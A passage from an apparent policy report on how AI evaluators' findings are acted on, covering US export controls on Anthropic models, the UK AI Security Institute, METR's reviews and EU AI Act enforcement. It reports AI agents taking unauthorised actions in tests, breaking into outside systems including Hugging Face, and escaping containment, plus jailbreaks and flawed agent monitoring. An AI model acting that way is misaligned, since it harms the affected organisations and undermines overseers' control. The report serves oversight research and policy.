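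The Commerce Department formally made the decision. But in Transformer's account, which relies partly on unnamed sources and other press reports, a struggle among people with access to the president determined the outcome. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but his office's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision.

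The centre may have had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, and the centre tested the new safeguard that Anthropic built in response. This safeguard blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. However, Transformer reports that it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

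The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Straits Times).

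Acting before an assessment is complete can be reasonable, because attackers can use a jailbreak as soon as they learn of it, and a short suspension may do less harm than a few weeks of delay. But this argument is weaker if the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. The centre had the staff and access to compare Fable with older models, and the government could have asked it to do so before cutting off users around the world.

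In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

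### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when the government asked it to limit the release. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer.

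OpenAI had already published its own assessment. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) places the model in OpenAI's "High" category for cyber risk, below "Critical", the highest. The model could find vulnerabilities and write parts of an attack, but in tests it could not complete an attack on well-defended targets by itself.

The centre's results are not public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that the centre tested the model further after the limited release, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The same source said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI scheduled the full release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

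OpenAI said that the government supported a wider release unless the extra testing raised concerns, so a bad result might have prolonged the delay, while a good one would only have confirmed OpenAI's existing plan. Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to both the delay and the approval.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The official may be right about the law, because the government gave Anthropic a binding order but only made a request to OpenAI. However, OpenAI received that request less than two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market,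 so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

The two models' known weaknesses do not explain why Fable received the harsher treatment. OpenAI discloses in its later safety report on GPT-5.6 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of cyberattack, although OpenAI had worked to fix them before the full release. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to the ban on Fable was narrow.

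### Controls that no assessor is known to have recommended

These decisions were the reverse of OSHA's 42-year delay over silica. The government restricted Fable three days after its release, with little visible use of its own assessor. The share of recommendations that regulators adopt would not reflect a control that nobody had recommended.

The government could move quickly because it used export controls, which took effect immediately. Before OSHA can change an exposure limit, it has to pass legal tests that delay protection but also force it to disclose its evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government lifted the controls on Fable because the original concern was weak or because Anthropic had fixed a serious problem.

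Members of Congress had trouble finding out what the policy was. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its approach to limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). In September, after the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued, the administration agreed to give the group key documents about its voluntary testing framework. It has since refused to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

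### Would moving closer to the White House help?

Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head. Earlier that month, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, without naming the centre as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. However, the centre might still gain influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that the centre and the NSA would play a "crucial role" in setting and monitoring standards for new models.

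In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders report to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. The report relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

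Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this argument, because White House officials and cabinet members made the important decisions. An assessor who regularly briefs them has a better chance of being heard than one several levels down in the Commerce Department. Raman's double role also leaves the centre without a full-time leader who could argue for its findings.

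Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, or for other political reasons. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of what the centre first concluded. The administration could also pressure a company it disliked, and the centre's tests would give that pressure scientific authority. None of the published reports shows that anyone has changed a finding.

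But the centre's place in the Commerce Department had not protected it much. The White House had removed one director and reportedly stopped the centre's public reports before the new arrangement existed. The NTSB's separate status, fixed terms and public record of replies give it better protection. With similar protections, a testing centre could advise the White House closely without depending on its approval. It would need them wherever it sat in the government.

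Some AI companies also want a stronger centre. In June, OpenAI called for it to be given more resources and responsibilities. Developers have worked with its staff for years, and they may prefer to be tested by a civilian body without legal powers rather than by security agencies that could delay a release. Sacks, the former AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow innovation no matter who ran it.

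### Bills to give the centre a legal basis

By July 2026 members of Congress were working on two bills. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing role into law. It would authorise $20 million for the centre, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But according to Transformer, the bill would in effect let the centre continue its present work, so developers could still ignore its findings.

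The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have the centre license private auditors of AI models. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats considered that part too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, although its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

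Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majority is unlikely to accept a broad override of state laws, but it could take up the provisions on the centre separately. Members of both parties have complained about the halt to the centre's reports, so a modest bill that made it permanent and required it to publish would have a reasonable chance. A bill that let the centre block releases would be harder to enact. Trump would have to sign it or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto, and his June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

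## AI companies: when the developer decides whether to follow the evaluator

The company that built an AI model normally decides whether it is safe enough to release, though the US government intervened in two releases in June 2026. After an external evaluator reports, the company chooses whether to fix a problem, delay the release or go ahead, as if a solvent manufacturer set its own workplace exposure limit after hearing from NIOSH. The company also decides whether to give an evaluator access, how much to show them, and often what they may publish.

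The arrangement can be fast because a developer can start changing a safeguard on the day it learns of a weakness, whereas OSHA has to gather evidence on each industry before it lowers a limit. But the developer bears the cost of a delay or a stricter safeguard, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI testing body in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether their safeguards work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described four of the institute's experts using a custom algorithm to get past a chatbot's refusals to help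 with a biological weapon.

Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It cannot block a release or compel a company to submit a model, according to AI Democratic Governance's *UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers* (2026).

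The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year or so, describes three planned levels of testing. Automated tests would give a first result within one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they showed something worrying, staff would spend another week or two attacking the model by hand. The most thorough level, which would involve outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, could take several weeks. The institute considered the science too immature for it to certify any model as safe.

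Its influence therefore depends on persuasion. The government told Parliament that the institute suggests safeguards to companies and had tested over 30 models, and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*). The answer does not include the number of weaknesses found or fixes made, so readers cannot calculate an adoption rate from it.

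Ministers once seemed likely to go further, and the headline of MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* mentioned statutory powers still to come. But by August 2026 the government had not announced compulsory testing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that the government could eventually legislate as part of its approach. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he later told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help, but that the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

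The argument for legally requiring developers to cooperate is that they can otherwise withdraw at any time, perhaps just when they have something to hide. A counterargument is that the companies with the most advanced models already cooperate, and if compelled they might hand over the minimum instead of helping the testers. A law would also have to define what it covers, and eWeek notes that a base model behaves differently from an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A law requiring tests would not necessarily let officials act on the results. To block a release, they would need a standard for failure, which the institute did not think the science could yet provide.

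### What developers say they fixed

A developer usually publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. One could measure adoption by counting the findings in these reports and the fixes that followed. But the developer chooses which findings to include, and some do not fit the count. For example, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses a test of whether that model could carry out covert sabotage. Anthropic had too little confidence in the result to rely on it and had no alternative test. A developer cannot fix this gap in the evidence by changing the model.

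The public record for 2026 does include several problems that outsiders found and developers answered:

| Problem | Found by | Developer's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | UK institute | OpenAI said it had worked to fix them | Addressed before full release |
| Jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 | Researchers at Amazon | Anthropic built a new safeguard | Fixed after release |
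| Flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI said it had patched those affecting production safeguards | Fixed later, according to OpenAI |
| Unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in tests | UK institute | Anthropic said it planned to assess the records | Open in September |

Developers reported acting in three of the four cases, once before full release. Four well-known cases cannot show how often developers follow evaluators, because companies have more reason to publicise a weakness they have fixed than one they have left alone.

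The evidence for the fixes is also uneven. The US testing centre tested Anthropic's new safeguard for Fable, but the two evaluators had not verified OpenAI's patches, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The NTSB, by contrast, closes a recommendation only after judging the recipient's action itself.

An evaluator can also have an effect before it recommends anything, and a count of recommendations would not include that effect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 test records, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. In August, while collecting records to share with an evaluator, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity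 incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The evaluator in that case was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models for several developers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes donations but is not paid by the companies, although they give it access to their models and free use of them.

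Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR reviews the arguments. Most of METR's advice concerns which claims a report's evidence supports and what the company should measure next. Anthropic has often changed its reports during this process. In early 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was given. Anthropic sent a revised version less than three weeks after the first, and METR expected the public text to reflect the revision. METR thought the revised report generally presented its evidence clearly, but suggested more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

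Another review found problems that were harder to correct. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with different wording and more answer options, and asked the company to report other measures that might give earlier warning.

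Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR still found in its second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR did agree that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. Correcting the text followed METR's advice only partly, at most, because a better survey would have required new research.

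In its next report, published in August and covering its models as of 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

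The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own. They thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. After hearing from the company, METR made minor wording changes and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions.

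The review is more a warning about the future than a complaint about the present. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance will not last as they improve, and Anthropic will then need better safeguards or better evidence. The company announced that it was giving METR staff much wider access five days before the review came out, so the review's publication cannot have prompted that decision.

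### The November assessment and Anthropic's threshold

Since mid-August METR had also been studying how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. If AI speeds up AI research, each new model helps to produce the next one sooner, and evaluators have less time to check each one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to be monitoring its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

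In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the internal version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the measures in that version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

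On 5 November METR published two documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal test scores, training measurements and staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

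That estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. A person who prepares experiments faster may also still have to wait for computers to run them.

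METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the total speed-up was exactly twofold, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.8, just short of the threshold. The range is too wide for this rough calculation to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it, according to a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

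Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some force, because publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the danger that METR was studying, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in keeping its lead.

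McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its policy. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows either basis.

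The filing came five days after METR's assessment but may have had other causes. Anthropic was already comparing its progress with the threshold, it had newer models than in July, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. Its view also differed somewhat from METR's, since METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. Outsiders would have to check separately whether Anthropic has taken the security and monitoring steps it planned, because meeting the threshold does not prove that it has.

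Anthropic wrote the threshold and can change it. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold" for automated research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve major advances in capability, but Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Anthropic also promises only to work towards comprehensive external review.

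### How independent is an evaluator that the company invites?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting "embedded" evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October it gave six METR staff access to its tools and systems close to that of its own risk team. It has no veto over the risk analyses they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. These terms are better than those of some other recent reviews:

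| Work | What evaluators could see | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk at Anthropic | The internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Review of monitoring at OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff over three weeks | It could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose this independently |
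| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Systems open to the company's own risk team | It cannot veto publication of risk analyses |

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The essay also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

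According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR disclosed that one co-author of the November assessment had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and it has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to step aside. The article also reports METR's statement that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time.

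METR's conclusions do not look like those of a captured assessor. It said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate even where it agreed with the company, and it placed the company closer to its threshold than the public report had. METR's weakness is its lack of power. A bank supervisor also sees confidential records, but the law lets the supervisor order the bank to change. Secrecy matters more for an evaluator that can put pressure on a company only through publicity.

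### The version problem

An evaluator's advice concerns the model it examined, but the developer may soon be using another. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date the August report applied to. In the meantime, Anthropic had finished training two more models, one in August or September and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's judgment that the risk was low therefore did not cover the newest models inside the company. For its November assessment, METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try them.

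Evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get, even when the underlying model is the same. In July 2026 the UK institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to find out the most they could do. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the tests, 17 of them by Mythos. The institute found no resulting harm. These results show how the underlying models can behave, but not how often the versions customers use would behave that way.

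The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may pass a test and then become more dangerous when the developer connects it to new tools, trains it further for a particular field or lets it process longer documents. The UK institute has recommended retesting after significant changes of this kind. But a developer that changes its product often would need frequent tests, and the most thorough ones take weeks.

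Rapid replacement also gives a developer frequent chances to fix problems. An airline may have to take an aircraft out of service to fit a new receiver, whereas an AI company can build a fix into a model it was going to release anyway, or hold the model back until the fix is ready. According to Amodei, Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Meanwhile, it gave selected partners access so that they could repair their own software. Amodei was defending the company's record, but the delay had a commercial cost and no regulator had ordered it.

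A fix in one version may not protect the next. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, had a coverage gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A developer can release several models in that time. The FDA's approach to medical software, testing each update against both the original and the latest version, would also help here, provided someone other than the developer could see the results.

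Advice about a company's methods stays useful longer than advice about one model. METR's advice to survey more staff with better questions applies to every later report, whereas a patch for one jailbreak may be irrelevant once the model is retired. Such advice is the closest an evaluator can get to a class-wide control. It is also harder to verify, because the evaluator has to return and see how the company works.

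### What the law requires of developers

Three American states, including California and New York, have passed laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

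Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A duty to publish a framework, report incidents or undergo an audit does not by itself oblige a developer to carry out an auditor's recommendations. An auditor's findings could still have legal consequences if they showed that the company had broken another duty, such as the duty to report incidents. California and New York do not require annual audits, so their laws give developers no auditor's recommendations to follow. Illinois guarantees an outside review by requiring an audit, whereas METR's reviews depend on access that a company can end.

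The draft Great American AI Act proposes licensing private auditors. This could keep out auditors who are unqualified or too close to the companies, but it would not by itself make their advice binding. Depending on its final wording, the draft's override of state laws could also end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. It would also replace significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, argued that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied that he had publicly supported a government power to block releases since June, and conceded that the company had made mistakes. Such a power would strengthen the evaluator's position more than an audit would, because a developer that ignored a serious warning would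 risk having the release blocked.

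## The EU AI Act: a scientific panel that warns and an office that decides

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand information from AI developers, test their models and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A panel of 60 scientists can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do.

These powers come from the 2024 AI Act and cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that provides such a model in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations are normally in this group. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu,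 a guide maintained by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, providers have had these duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Only the Commission can enforce the duties, through its AI Office.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for a renewable two-year term, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most members are academics. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

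The panel is much closer to the decision-maker than the NTSB is to the FAA. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run its secretariat, and the Commission appoints its chair on the members' recommendation. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Red Book committee would have seen some benefit in this closeness, because assessors and regulators need to talk. But the closeness may also make panel members less willing to issue a formal warning that the Office does not want.

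### From an alert to a control

The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. Members can start preparing one on their own initiative. The full procedure, from suspicion to control, has six steps:

1. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, under the European Commission's *Article 90*.
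2. A majority of members, 31 if all 60 seats are filled, votes to send the alert. It has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The Office then either closes the alert or informs a board of member state representatives that it will act.
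4. The Commission can require the provider to supply documents and other information by a date it sets, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
5. The Office can test the model or have independent experts do so, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can do this if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert.
6. The Commission can "request" that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.

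A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for those two failures.

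The Office can start at step 4 without an alert, for example after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. But it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the Office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not set this condition for withdrawing a model. The withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect strong evidence for the harsher measure.

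The Commission can demand deeper access than most external evaluators get. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and anything else the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing.

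Neither an alert nor an investigation stops the provider from selling the model. The provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make them binding and close the case. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The Commission can act sooner if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, and needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. However, this power would be hard to use if a model was dangerous but its provider had followed every rule.

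### An alert can be closed without an explanation

The implementing regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it requires them in a less serious situation. If a third of the panel's members support asking the Commission to obtain information from a provider and the Office refuses, the Office must tell the panel why.

Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Lawmakers seem to have expected more, since they wrote in the Act's preamble that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*), but a preamble cannot override an article.

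The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but this requirement does not mention alerts. Unless the Commission treats an alert as an opinion, the Office could receive one and close it two weeks later without leaving any public record.

### What the Office has done since August

*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the European Commission, describes the Office's technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when discussion is not enough.

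The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday, but the Office may have sent the requests in batches.

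One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and how companies monitor models already on the market, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, gave lower figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

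The Office has also looked into incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry public on 14 October. The Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

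Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it applies to models that a company has put on the EU market, and these agents were being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A company that already sold the same model in the EU would have a weaker argument that the Act does not apply. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, the Office may be able to do little about an alert on a model that a company uses only internally.

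The panel has taken part in the inquiry but is not known to have issued an alert. Virkkunen called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the incidents. Members then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

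On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The Office briefed members on its enforcement and invited them to suggest topics. They spent the afternoon planning work on evaluation methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Neither the European Commission's account of the meeting nor its page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions a qualified alert. An alert may have gone unreported, but the panel had existed for less than six months, and an alert about the summer's incidents would have told the Office little, since it was already investigating them.

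Nobody can calculate an adoption rate because there are no known alerts. The Office used the panel's questions, but it had asked for help, so we can infer little from this about how it would treat an unwelcome warning.

### What independence the Office expects of evaluators

Under the Act, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta had not by May 2026, according to Christoph. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

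Under the code, signatories involve external evaluators in assessing their models' systemic risks. The evaluations must address specific risks, meet high scientific standards and reflect how people are likely to use the model. The Office wants evaluators to have expertise in the risk concerned and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. At a workshop in July 2026, it proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations attended and asked, among other things, for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The Office replied in an October report but said its views could still change. Virkkunen said the Office had also sent companies guidance on external evaluation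 with its requests for information.

The rules are more detailed for experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and any contracts they have had with the provider under investigation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider under investigation can object to the choice.

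A strict reading of these rules could exclude many of the best-qualified people, because evaluators often learn to test advanced models by working with the companies that make them. Christoph says very few independent evaluators can assess such models. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly to do the tests, which would help, but they would then be working for the body they are supposed to warn.

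### Duty to respond, deadline and default compared with REACH

The Commission also makes the final decisions under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, so comparing the two laws shows how it handles advice under different rules. The table compares a qualified alert with an expert opinion on a company's application to keep using a dangerous chemical.

| | REACH authorisation | AI Act alert |
|---|---|---|
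| Duty to respond | The Commission must decide on the application, and needs strong evidence to depart from the opinion | The Office must decide whether to act, with no stated duty to explain a refusal |
| Deadline | Three months for a draft decision | Two weeks to decide whether to act, and no fixed limit in Articles 91 to 93 for imposing a control |
| Default | A company that applied on time may continue using the chemical | The provider may continue to offer the model |

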